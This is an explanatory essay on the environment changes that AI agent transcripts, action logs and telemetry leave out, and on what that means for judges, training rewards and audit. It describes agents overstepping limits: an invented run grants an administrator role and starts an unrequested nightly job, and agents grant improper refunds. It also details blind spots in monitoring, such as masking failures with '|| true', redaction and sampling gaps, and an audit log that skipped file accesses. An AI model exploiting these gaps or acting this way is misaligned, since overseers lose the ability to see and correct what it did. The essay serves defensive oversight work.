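# Environment state changes that AI agent transcripts and action logs do not record

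## What a transcript contains and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software that can delete files, send messages, spend money or change permissions. The people and models who judge an agent's work usually read a transcript of the run, which records, in order, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the text the tools returned. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a transcript that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the message doesn't match the database, a reader who has only the transcript may be unable to tell.

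### The agent loop

A language model produces text and can't open a file or send an email by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs, the model writes a structured request for one of them, known as a *tool call*, and other software carries it out. The software that passes calls and results back and forth is the *harness*.

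A concrete case helps. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop with 1,000 orders in its database, where one language model plays the customer and the agent under test handles the requests. Suppose the customer wants to return a water bottle. One round of the loop then goes like this:

1. The model writes a call to the return tool, with the order number, the item number and the payment method for the refund.
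2. The harness hands the call to a program, which runs it on the shop's database.
3. The order's status in the database changes to "return requested".
4. The program sends back a string, the *return text*.
5. The harness adds the call and the return text to the conversation and gives the whole thing back to the model, which writes either another call or a message to the customer.

Coding agents work the same way. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex runs in a loop until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as a confirmation that it has added the file the user wanted. Bolin notes that the agent's output also includes the changes its tool calls made to the user's machine. Often the main product is the code on the disk.

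The result of a tool call is the model's only information about what the call did. In Anthropic's tool system, the model receives a tool's description and the result of each call, but never the code that ran in between. According to *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic's reference page for the format, the content of a result is optional, so a valid result may contain only an identifier matching it to the call. A delete command with a wildcard could therefore remove one file or a thousand and leave the same call and result in the conversation.

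### A complete record of the exchange, a partial record of the world

Call everything an agent can change the *environment state*: files, database rows, permissions, sent messages, account balances. Yao and colleagues write the effect of a tool call as a function,

$$(s, a) \mapsto (s', o)$$

where $s$ is the database before the call, $a$ is the call, $s'$ is the database afterwards and $o$ is the return text. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can look at $s$ directly. The agent can only query it through further calls, and the customer can't even read the exchange between the agent and the tools.

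A transcript collects the $a$'s and the $o$'s. It contains $s$ and $s'$ only so far as some return text happened to describe them.

This applies beyond a single benchmark. Researchers who train agents commonly model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. For *Agent World Model* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial training applications, each with a database as the state and tool responses as the observations. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in the same terms. For agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) notes that the screen and the page structure expose only part of an application's state.

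Anthropic's guide to evaluations defines a transcript as the complete record of a trial, which is right in the sense that the transcript contains every message, call and result. It leaves out any difference between the states $s$ and $s'$ that did not appear in the observation $o$.

How much a transcript's omissions matter depends on what else the reader has. Tools in τ-bench are deterministic, so someone with the starting database, the tools' code and the list of calls could rerun the calls and get the final database without reading any return text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *AJ-Bench*. To test judges that can inspect an environment, they rebuilt the environments by executing the recorded actions in order. For the office tasks, they first had to remove every task whose final state varied between runs. Actions on a live mail server or bank account cannot be rerun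 this way. Sending a message again, for example, would not show who received it the first time.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to send a slide deck to a group, and the agent sends it. The transcript looks like routine internal email, but the group's membership list includes an address outside the company. The transcript doesn't show this because the list is stored in the environment and the agent never made a call to retrieve it.

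That case is invented, but the same paper also reports measurements. Setia and colleagues gave one judge the transcript and gave another judge, running on the same model, read-only access to the environment without the transcript. Across three sets of test tasks, both judges reached a verdict on 127 confirmed harms. Both caught 66 of them, only the judge with environment access caught another 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and both missed 18. These results show that the gap occurs in practice, but the proportions vary so much between sets of tasks that the totals shouldn't be taken as a rate for agents in general.

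In eight of the 10 harms that only the transcript judge caught, the harm was that the agent followed an instruction it should have refused, and the environment ended up as it had been before. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem when they designed their scoring. An agent can process a return without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and the final database will still look correct. A transcript holds evidence that the environment doesn't, so checking only the database would miss some violations.

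### Other records, and the part a judge reads

Developers keep other records besides full transcripts. An *action log* lists the calls an agent made, often without the full return texts or the model's reasoning. It omits most of the $o$'s as well as the states. The system the agent acts on, such as a mail server, database or cloud provider, keeps its own *service audit log*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* more generally as a chronological record of a system's activities, including who accessed it and which operations ran.

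Setia and colleagues point out that the agent being judged writes part of its own transcript, and that removing its commentary only partly fixes this, because the agent also chose the calls that remain. By contrast, a service writes its audit log regardless of how the agent describes the run.

Even the conversation that the model works from may not be kept in full. A single request to a coding agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can only take in so much text at once. Codex therefore compacts the conversation when it passes a set length, replacing the earlier items with a shorter list. Whether the longer version is kept depends on how the developer has set up logging.

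A *judge* is a person or model that scores a run, and the *view* is the part of the available record that the judge gets. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) treats preparing the view as an explicit step in judging. Before a model can judge a run, a function has to turn the run into an input, which can be anything from a bare list of actions to a summary by another model. In the same study, the human experts who labelled the 1,302 web-browsing runs could open the environment when the screenshots left them unsure. The model judges, whose verdicts the study compared with those labels, had only the input prepared for them.

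A *state check* inspects the environment itself after the run, often by comparing it with a copy from before the run, and does not rely on the record. State checks vary in how much they cover. A sample configuration for a refund task in Anthropic's guide checks only for a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed", so it would still pass if the agent also cancelled somebody else's order. τ-bench would fail that run because it compares the entire final database with the single correct one. The cancellation is a *side effect*, a change in the environment state that the task did not ask for. Catching it takes either a check broad enough to include it or a record that mentions it.

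### What happens to a judge's score

A developer can use scores to test whether a new version of an agent is better than the last. They run the agent on a few hundred tasks, the judge marks each run, and they compare the pass rate with last month's. An error in the judging then produces a wrong number, which may mislead whoever reads it but doesn't change the agent.

The same score can also be used as a reward to train the agent. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1.0 if their judge rules a task completed, 0.1 if partly completed and 0 otherwise. The agent attempts each task 16 times. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge passes 4 of the 16 attempts and gives the other 12 a zero, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then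 makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same number, including a needless deletion in the middle of an attempt that the judge passed.

The judge in *Agent World Model* reads the transcript and a report on how the database changed. Without that report, the judge would produce a *transcript-based reward*, a training signal computed only from the transcript or a part of it.

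### Why developers judge the text anyway

Evaluators score transcripts mainly because someone has to write a state check, usually a separate one for every task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of model judges for agents that operate computers, notes that hand-written checks cover a small number of curated tasks and that many real tasks have no checkable outcome. Stored runs are even harder to check, because there is no live environment left to inspect, only the text or screenshots.

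People could read the runs, but slowly. Sun and colleagues estimate that their 1,019 labelled runs took roughly 800 hours of human labour. They then used models to label a training corpus of nearly 100,000 judgments, which would have taken people almost 80,000 hours at the same pace.

Programmed checks also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting good work that their designers did not foresee. When Lù and colleagues compared the official rules of several web benchmarks with their experts' labels, the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts had called successful. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Wang and colleagues note that maintainers or users of WebArena, τ²-bench and SWE-Bench later had to correct earlier misjudgments,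 and they give this as a reason for leaving the final verdict to a model.

Still, where a good programmed check exists, it is more accurate than a judge reading the transcript. *OpenComputer* (2026) scored 120 runs both ways, and its programmed checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of them, while its model judge agreed on 95. The paper attributes the gap to the judge seeing only a narrow window of the terminal and having to infer the rest, whereas the check reads the application's state. The difference between this result and the 55.9% from the web benchmarks probably reflects how well the checks were written in each case, and writing them well takes too much work for developers to repeat for every task. A middle course is to let a model judge inspect the environment. In *AJ-Bench*, this raised the judges' F1 score, which penalises both missed successes and false ones, by an average of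 0.13, but only to 0.72 out of 1.

Anthropic advises using programmed graders where possible and model graders where necessary. This sensible advice means that transcript judges are used mostly on tasks for which nobody has written a check, and those tasks usually have no second measurement that would expose a wrong verdict. It therefore matters which changes to the environment nobody can recover from the text of a run, and how judging from that text alone affects the scores and the agents trained on them.

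## How the effects of a tool call go missing from the text

Stripe, a payments company, lets a program delete a customer with one call. According to Stripe's *Delete a customer*, the reply has three fields: an identifier, the type of object, and `"deleted": true`. The call also cancels any active subscriptions, erases the stored card details and blocks further operations on the customer, such as adding a new subscription, but the reply includes none of these effects.

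When an agent deletes a Stripe customer, the reply is the same whether or not the customer had a subscription, so a judge can't tell from it whether the deletion cancelled one. A judge who knows Stripe's rules can infer that nobody will be able to add a subscription to that customer again. The deletion is in the text, but in a run of several hundred calls it is one line that a judge can easily miss.

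### Absent, inferable and overlooked effects

An effect is *absent* from the text when two runs could have the same transcript and environment rules even though the effect happened in only one of them. The lost subscription is absent unless an earlier call listed it. An effect is *inferable* when the text doesn't mention it but the text and the rules together imply it. It is *overlooked* when the text states it but the judge misses it.

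Better documentation helps a judge with inferable effects but not with absent ones. Adding more text to the record can make an absent effect visible, but the extra text can also cause the judge to overlook it.

Whether a change can be inferred also depends on who is reading. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run IT support and other internal processes. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which run in the background when somebody changes a record. The researchers gave three models from late 2025 a sequence of one to five calls, along with the layout of the tables, descriptions of the tools and some examples, and asked them to predict every resulting change in the database. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of changes in both the predicted and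 real lists by the number in either. The models averaged 18% to 22%. Some of the misses were unavoidable, because the models saw neither the workflows' code nor, for the first call, the starting state. But a general-purpose model judging a company's agent would usually lack the same information.

A judge can look up a tool's effects in its description, but the description may omit some of them. Many agents get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling tools on other people's servers. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 such tools with their code. Their checker, which was built on a language model, found a mismatch in 1,907 of them. On a hand-checked sample of 400, 96% of the mismatches it reported were real. An undeclared side effect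 was the main problem in about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly one in 40 of all the tools.

MCP also lets a supplier flag a tool as destructive. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) read the flags on 98,291 tools and found that 3.1% declared a destructive operation. They did not run any of the tools, so their study doesn't show how many should have carried the flag. Even a correct flag is only a yes or no, so a judge would still have to find out what the tool destroys. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that 3,093 of 10,831 MCP servers lacked descriptions of their return values, so a judge who reads "ok" from one of those servers cannot look up what it covers.

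### Reach wider than the return text

In a relational database, a *foreign key* links a row in one table to a row in another, such as an invoice to its customer. A designer can set up the link so that deleting the customer also deletes the invoices, which is called a cascading delete. According to the documentation for the PostgreSQL database, a successful delete returns the word `DELETE` and a count, so deleting 40 customers returns `DELETE 40`. In *Number of rows affected by ON CASCADE*, a question to the PostgreSQL mailing list, Dan noted that this count covers only the table in the command and asked how to get a total that includes the cascaded rows.

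The documentation for SQLite, a small database built into many programs, describes the same gap. SQLite's function for counting changed rows leaves out rows changed by foreign keys and by triggers, which are pieces of code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. A second function includes both and counts from when the connection opened, so a tool could call it before and after a delete and report the difference.

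Deletions cascade further in business services than in databases. According to *Delete a customer*, from the billing service Chargebee, deleting a customer also deletes their subscriptions, invoices, credit notes and payment methods. By default, it also removes the payment methods from the separate company that processes the cards. The figures in the reports on payments, new revenue, signups and refunds change too. The sample reply contains the customer's record but none of these other changes. PayPal's *Customer: Delete* describes a similar call, which deletes all the customer's payment methods and cancels their recurring subscriptions. Its example reply is `success`, with the value `true`.

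Some commands that act on everything matching a pattern list what they affected, and others don't. On Unix systems, `rm *.log` normally prints nothing. Kubernetes runs programs in containers across a cluster of machines, and a Baeldung tutorial uses `kubectl delete pods --all -A` to delete every pod (a running group of containers) in the cluster. The output has one line for each pod. The first is a test pod created for the tutorial, and the other seven belong to Kubernetes itself, including the cluster's own database and the server that accepts commands. The text is complete in this case, but a judge may see a column of lines ending in "deleted" and not read the names.

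Kubernetes' *KEP-3895* (2023), a design proposal, describes a similar typing mistake. A user wants to delete all the storage claims in one part of the cluster, but types `pv` instead of `pvc` and deletes every storage volume in the whole cluster. The mistake is visible in the call, but a judge has to know the difference between `pv` and `pvc` to recognize its effect.

### Errors that pass for success, and the reverse

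*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes signalled failures, such as a timeout or an error code, from unsignalled ones, where the status looks like success but the content is empty, truncated or corrupted. Ordinary software produces the unsignalled kind by design. PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 0` when it deletes no rows and does not treat this as an error. A trigger can also prevent some matching rows from being deleted, which lowers the count. When a user cancels a deletion in Kubernetes' interactive mode, the command prints that it has cancelled but still returns exit code 0, the usual code for success. In a log that keeps only exit codes, this looks like a completed deletion. Agents can also hide failures themselves by ending a shell command with `|| true`, which makes the shell report success even if the command failed.

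*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials with six models, in which the researchers planted faults in the agents' tools. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had no fault, so wrong values raised the rate by 32 percentage points and reported errors raised it by 64.5. Asking the agents to check after every call did not close the gap. The trials tested agents doing the work, not judges reading about it afterwards, but a judge with only the transcript sees the same plausible wrong value.

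A silent failure may start outside the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, attributes silent failures to the whole chain of agent, wrapper, programming interface and tool. The wrapper, the code that translates the agent's request for the service, can drop a warning that the service sent.

A transcript can also report a failure when the call worked. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent pays an invoice, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent tries again and the company pays twice. The transcript contains one failed payment and one successful one, which looks like competent recovery from an error. An agent that gets no acknowledgement could instead assume that the payment went through, but this may leave the invoice unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened.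 *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that popular agent benchmarks leave such cases out because they assume that every response accurately reflects what happened.

### Chained effects

A tool call can trigger other programs whose results are not included in the reply. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two workflows. An agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. One workflow lowers an employee's clearance by a level when they hold more than three items. This triggers the other workflow, which removes any items the employee is no longer cleared to hold. Both of the agent's calls return success, but the employee ends up with a lower clearance and without equipment they had before.

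Long chains are normal on such platforms. In the paper's sample record of an update to an incident (a support ticket), the database logged 88 changes across four tables, with 78 entries created and 10 modified. Most were in tables that track response times and other metrics and are probably harmless, but a judge can't tell whether any are harmful without seeing them.

*Webhooks* extend such chains from one company's systems to another's. A webhook is a message that a service sends automatically to a web address when an event occurs, for example to notify a mailing system that an account has closed. The reply to the program that closed the account usually doesn't include what the mailing system did.

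Installing software can also have effects that the transcript doesn't show, because a package can include *install scripts*, programs that run on the user's machine during installation and can do anything the user can. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, now has commands to approve or deny these scripts before they run. The transcript then includes the approval, but not what the approved script changed.

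### Delayed effects

When Chargebee receives a call to delete a customer, it only schedules the deletion, which it carries out a few minutes later. The customer record in its sample reply therefore still contains `"deleted": false`. A judge who takes this literally will conclude that the deletion failed. An agent that looks up the customer right away may find the record intact and conclude the same, and a state check that runs too soon may also report a failure.

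A charge can arrive even later, after a subscription has been canceled. Stripe's *Cancel a subscription* says that the customer won't be charged again for the subscription, but that any pending invoice items will still be charged at the end of the period unless someone deletes them. A judge who knows this rule can infer only that a charge is possible, because it depends on whether the account has pending items.

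Scheduled jobs have no natural end. The tool returns text confirming that the job exists, and the transcript ends when the agent finishes, but the job keeps running and costing money. MCP has an experimental feature for slow operations, in which the tool returns a reference number and the agent asks for the status later. The agent can ask only if it is still running, and Trofimov and Novikov note that the reference number can get lost on the way.

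### Lasting permissions

On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, `attach-role-policy` gives a role a new set of permissions. In the AWS documentation's example, the command attaches a read-only policy and produces no output. A transcript of the run therefore contains only the call, which names the role and the policy, and an empty result. It doesn't list the people and programs that can use the role, so a judge can't tell who has just gained access.

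The judge can infer that the permission outlasts the task only by noticing that no later call removes it. Nothing goes wrong in the run itself, and months may pass before anyone uses the permission for something else.

Other permission changes are side effects of an unrelated call. Shi and colleagues found an MCP tool that is described only as saving generated server code to a file. The tool also changes the file's permissions so that every user on the machine can run it. A judge has no reason to suspect this from the description or the call.

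### Effects on other people, and disclosures

When a program shares a Google Drive file with a person or group, Google emails them by default. Google's *Method: permissions.create* documents the setting, `sendNotificationEmail`. If an agent leaves it out of the call, Google still sends the email, and a reader who knows the default can infer this. If the agent shares the file with a group, the transcript doesn't show how many people are in it, as in the earlier example of a slide deck that went to an outside address through a mailing list.

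People also act on what they receive. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's cases, a company sends an offer to a supplier and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds and the return text is accurate, but it doesn't include the supplier's reaction, which happened in another organisation, possibly while the agent was not running.

A disclosure can be harder to spot than a message because it need not change anything on the user's side. Shi and colleagues found a tool whose description offers to convert a "local PDF file" to text, but whose code uploads the file to an external service. Comparing the user's disk before and after the run would reveal only the new text file the user had asked for. Shi and colleagues also found a tool that is supposed to echo a message but adds a secret key from the server to its reply. That disclosure is in the return text, so it is also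 in every copy of the transcript.

### The same text from a different target

Deleting a deployment named `nginx` in Kubernetes produces the line `deployment.apps "nginx" deleted`, according to Kubernetes' documentation page *delete*. The line doesn't include the cluster or the *namespace*, a division within a cluster. If the command doesn't specify them either, they come from a configuration file on the machine. The transcript, including the call, can therefore be identical whether the agent deleted a test copy of a website or the one customers are using.

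Last Week In Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending June 22, 2025* (2025) reports a change that adds the namespace to this output because the old text could be ambiguous. This helps when test and production are separate namespaces in one cluster. Many companies instead use two clusters with the same namespace names in both, so the new output is as ambiguous for them as the old.

The key that a program sends with a Stripe request determines whether the request affects test data or real money. In Stripe's *Delete a customer*, the sample request has a key beginning with `sk_test`, and the reply has no field showing whether the request ran in test mode. Developers keep keys out of transcripts because anyone who reads a key can use it, but this also removes the only sign of whether the deleted customer was real.

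### An invented example: 40 closed accounts

Several of these effects can occur in one short run. Suppose that a company asks an agent to close 40 inactive customer accounts. This example is invented. The agent makes four calls:

1. It deletes every account that matches the filter "inactive". The return text is "40 deleted".
2. It grants the company's clean-up program an administrator role in the billing system. The return text is "role granted".
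3. It creates a nightly job in which that program looks for newly inactive accounts. The return text is "job created".
4. It closes the support ticket. The return text is "done".

The database also deleted 310 invoices by cascade. A webhook alerted the mailing system, which sent 40 emails to the former customers. The clean-up program still has its role. The job costs $12 a night, or $4,380 a year if nobody stops it.

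| Change | Status in the text | What a judge would need | Could a return text state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 accounts deleted | Stated | Nothing more | It did |
| Which 40 accounts | Absent | The list of matches | Yes |
| 310 invoices deleted | Loss of some invoices inferable; number absent | The cascade rule, and a count | Yes |
| 40 emails sent | Inferable | Knowledge of the webhook | Only if the mailing system reports back in time |
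| Administrator role granted | Stated, easily overlooked | Attention | It did |
| Role still in place afterwards | Inferable | To notice that no call removes it | It could give an expiry date, or the lack of one |
| Job runs every night | Stated in the call only | To read the call as well as the reply | Yes |
| Job costs $12 a night | Absent | The price and the amount of data | Only as an estimate |

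A judge with this transcript would probably pass the run, because the user asked for 40 closures and the first return text contains that number. The company might then discover at its next tax audit that 310 invoices are missing.

The agent could also have made the same four calls on a test copy of the database and got the same four replies. The transcript would look just as good, even though no customer would have lost anything and the agent would not have done the task.

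### What a better return text could fix

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta and colleagues had models read 50 runs in which a background workflow had led to a broken rule, and asked them to name the rule and the action responsible. With only the tools' ordinary replies, four models answered correctly in 4% to 6% of cases. When the researchers added *table audits*, which list each changed field with its old and new value, the models answered correctly in 24% to 42% of cases.

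The audits also helped agents that were doing the work themselves. The share of tasks they completed without breaking a rule rose from 2–8% to 14–30%, depending on the model. This increase shows that missing text was a large part of the difficulty, but the researchers designed these tasks around hidden violations, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary runs go wrong.

Even with the audits, the models missed most of the violations, so missing information was only part of the problem. They did much better on runs with a single violation, where they scored 70% to 80%. Runs with several violations were about twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens (word fragments) against 53,000, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the models lost track in the longer text and overlooked changes that it now recorded. The extra text also raised the average cost of a task for GPT-5.1 from $0.14 to $0.41.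 Even the audits left out some changes, because the researchers had removed system tables in which one action can cause hundreds of them.

Small additions to the return text avoid most of that problem. A count of affected rows for each table would reveal a cascade, and a field naming the environment would distinguish test from production. An AWS command that now prints nothing could print the role's full permissions. The results of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* suggest that explicitly reporting failures would help too. KEP-3895 introduced an interactive mode that lists everything a deletion will remove before it happens, so the user can stop it.

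Developers can also state a tool's effects in its description. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for agents, writes the effects of database triggers into the descriptions of the tools that set them off. The agent can then plan for these effects without seeing the triggers' code. A judge can infer the effects too, if it gets the descriptions along with the calls.

All of these fixes depend on the tool having information about the effect when it replies. A tool that schedules a job can report the timetable and perhaps an estimated price, but not next month's bill. An email tool can report that a message went out, but not what the recipient did about it. An agent or a judge can sometimes find out about later effects by querying the service again, if the service offers a way to look up the outcome and one of them is still there to check. For the lost acknowledgement, Trofimov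 and Novikov argue that nothing on the agent's side is enough by itself, and that the service has to offer either such a lookup or a safe way to repeat the request. They see no remedy once the supplier has acted on the offer, and the company's only protection is to control when the supplier first sees it.

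## How logging settings decide what a judge sees

Even if a tool returns text that lists every effect of a call, the text helps a judge only if someone saves it. Software determines which actions to record, whether to store their contents, where to cut long outputs and when to delete the record. Someone then chooses which part the judge reads. Companies control most of this through settings, and by default the leading coding agents send those companies none of the returned text.

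### What agents record by default

Coding agents can leave a session transcript on the user's machine. They can also send *telemetry*, a stream of reports about what the program is doing, which a company can collect from all its staff on a central server. A researcher who ran the agent can open the transcript, but a security team responsible for hundreds of developers will usually work from the telemetry.

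Much of this telemetry follows an open standard called OpenTelemetry. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a draft list of the fields a program should record when it calls a language model. The draft requires the type of operation and the model's provider, and recommends token counts. The messages, which contain the tool calls and return texts, are "Opt-In", so a program that follows the draft omits them unless someone enables them. Tool descriptions are also opt-in because they can be long, although a judge may need them to infer what a call did.

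Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports nothing to a company's server until someone turns telemetry on, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. After that, each finished tool call produces a record with the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of the input and output in bytes. The record omits the arguments and the return text. For tools on an MCP server that the user has added, Anthropic also replaces the name with `mcp_tool`, so the records of a deletion and a harmless lookup might differ only in timing and size. Separate settings add the user's prompts, the arguments and the return texts. The setting for return texts works only with *traces*, linked records of everything that followed from one request, which are still in beta and have their own switch.

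OpenAI's Codex also keeps export off by default. If a company turns it on, Codex redacts the user's prompt but includes a snippet of each tool's output, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex also sends anonymous usage counts to OpenAI unless the user opts out. These counts include the name of the internal tool, such as `shell`, but not the command it ran, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, keeps both telemetry and detailed traces off by default, according to *Observability with OpenTelemetry*. If a user turns telemetry on, Google records the name and arguments of each function the agent calls.

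Logging defaults can differ between two products from one company. Anthropic also sells Cowork, an agent for office work. Niemi, writing for the log-search company Elastic, points out that Cowork's telemetry includes full details of user prompts and tool use by default, whereas Claude Code redacts prompts and arguments. A reviewer comparing the two agents' logs would find many more questionable actions in Cowork's, even if both agents behaved equally well.

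### What gets lost with full logging on

Turning on every setting still doesn't produce a complete record, partly because programs cut long values. When a company logs tool arguments, Claude Code truncates any single value over 512 characters and limits the whole set to about 4,000. If an agent passes 40 customer identifiers of 18 characters each as one comma-separated string, the string is 759 characters long and the log keeps only the first 27 identifiers. Shell commands are an exception, because Claude Code also stores the full command in another field. Claude Code cuts return texts at 60 KB by default, but it marks the ones it cuts and records their original length, so a judge can at least tell that something is missing.

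Claude Code adds a tool's output to a trace only if the call succeeds. If a tool deletes half the files in a folder and then raises an error, the trace contains none of its output, though a separate record can hold the error message.

*Sampling* loses whole runs. A company with heavy traffic may keep only a fraction of its traces, and often decides which to keep as each one begins. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model, and server address and port as fields that can matter for this decision. None of them depends on what the agent does later, so a sampler using them is as likely to drop a harmful run as a harmless one. If 10 runs out of 10,000 delete the wrong records and the company keeps a random 10% of runs, the chance that it keeps none of the 10 is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

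Sampling is a bad way to look for rare accidents because it discards most of them before anyone can search the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that occasionally deletes a database. A person can easily check the few cases that a search turns up, so the paper recommends designing the search to miss as few as possible.

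*Redaction* removes sensitive text, often starting with the user's prompt. Without the prompt, a judge can't tell whether a change was a side effect or part of the task. Redaction can also hide why an agent broke a rule. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often agents gave in on 13 of τ-bench's airline tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. If the customer's messages had been redacted, a judge would have seen the refund but not the pressure that led to it.

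OpenAI (2026) describes how the company runs Codex internally and shows a configuration with prompt logging switched on instead of the redacted setting. When security software flags something unusual on an employee's machine, a model reads the original request along with the tool activity, approvals and results, and sends its analysis to the security team.

### Work that happens outside the main record

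An agent can hand part of a job to another agent, called a *sub-agent*. In Claude Code's traces, a sub-agent's calls appear beneath the call that started it. Traces are off by default, and without them a reader has to work out from separate events which agent did what.

Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings on to the programs it starts, so a deployment script that could report its own activity has no destination for its reports. The log then records only the command that started the script, which may have made hundreds of changes. Background work can also go unrecorded. If Claude Code moves a web search to the background to let a waiting message through, the agent receives the search result but the trace doesn't include it.

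Staff can start Claude Code from a chat channel through a product called Claude Tag. These sessions run in the cloud without the organisation's server-managed settings, so someone has to configure their telemetry separately. An administrator who has turned on logging for every laptop may not realise this.

Reports can also fail to arrive. Codex can't reach a company's log server when its network access is off, which is a sensible setting for risky work. Claude Code can run a script to get its login for the log server, and if the script fails, the server receives nothing until the script works again. An empty log may therefore mean that the agent did nothing or that its reports didn't arrive.

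### Summaries and deletion

A company that saved only the compacted version of a long Codex conversation would lose the original return texts. Claude Code can avoid this by saving the full text of every model request to a file. But each request contains the conversation so far, so a long run produces many copies of the same text.

Retention settings determine how long a log is available to a judge. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A judge with 30 days of logs can investigate a deletion that somebody notices the next morning. But if nobody misuses a permission until three months after an agent grants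 it, the log no longer contains the call that granted it.

A company can set how many days Claude Code keeps session data on a user's own machine, but the clean-up runs only when somebody starts the program, so an unused laptop can keep transcripts past the limit.

### Choosing the judge's view

Whoever runs the judge then chooses how much of the remaining record to show it. Kirgis and colleagues used two judge models to examine whether good work on τ-bench's airline tasks was being marked wrong. They gave the judges the full prompt, the agent's log, its final answer and the reference answer, but withheld the benchmark's verdict. The judges decided whether each run deserved a pass, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

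Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, the 13 models would solve 20.8% of all the tasks five times out of five and 40.0% of the sound ones, which implies about 1.6% of the flawed ones. The judges could look for these contradictions only because they were shown the policy and the reference answer. If they had seen only the agent's actions, the flawed tasks would have looked like failures by the agent.

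A log may not contain all the background needed to interpret it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) works through an example with Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, using logs to check whether a test of 40 hacking challenges had worked as intended. Interpreting the logs required knowing that the agents worked in a Linux container with a command line and Python, and that nobody had explicitly told them this was an evaluation.

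Kirgis and colleagues also want evaluators to log the judge's input, instructions and decision. If a judge passes a run that later proves harmful, evaluators need the logged input to tell whether the judge overlooked evidence of the damage or never received any.

### Four settings for the account-closing run

The invented run from the previous section, in which an agent closes 40 inactive accounts, shows how much a setting can matter. Suppose the company keeps one of these four records:

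| Setting | What the judge reads | What the setting removes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the conversation | The request, four calls and four return texts | Nothing |
| Names, times and sizes only | Four calls that succeeded | The filter, the count, the role and the timetable |
| Arguments but no return texts | The filter "inactive", the administrator role and the nightly timetable | The number of accounts deleted |
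| Calls and return texts, with the prompt blacked out | "40 deleted", the administrator role and the nightly timetable | Whether anybody asked for any of it |

The second setting is close to Claude Code's default once telemetry is on. If the deletion had removed 99 accounts instead of 40, the record would probably be identical, because "40 deleted" and "99 deleted" have the same number of characters. With the third setting, a judge could still object to the administrator role, the most obvious problem in the run, but couldn't tell whether the filter had matched 40 accounts or 4,000. The fourth setting shows the judge the correct number, but the judge can't verify it.

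None of the four contains the 310 invoices, the 40 emails or the $12 a night, because a logging setting can only keep or discard the text that the agent's software received.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log

A service's own audit log should avoid some of these problems, but it too records only what its designers set it to record. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's files, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show which files Copilot used. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the log recording the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Korman found the gap by accident while testing a product that relied on the log. Further tests showed that a user could also cause it on purpose.

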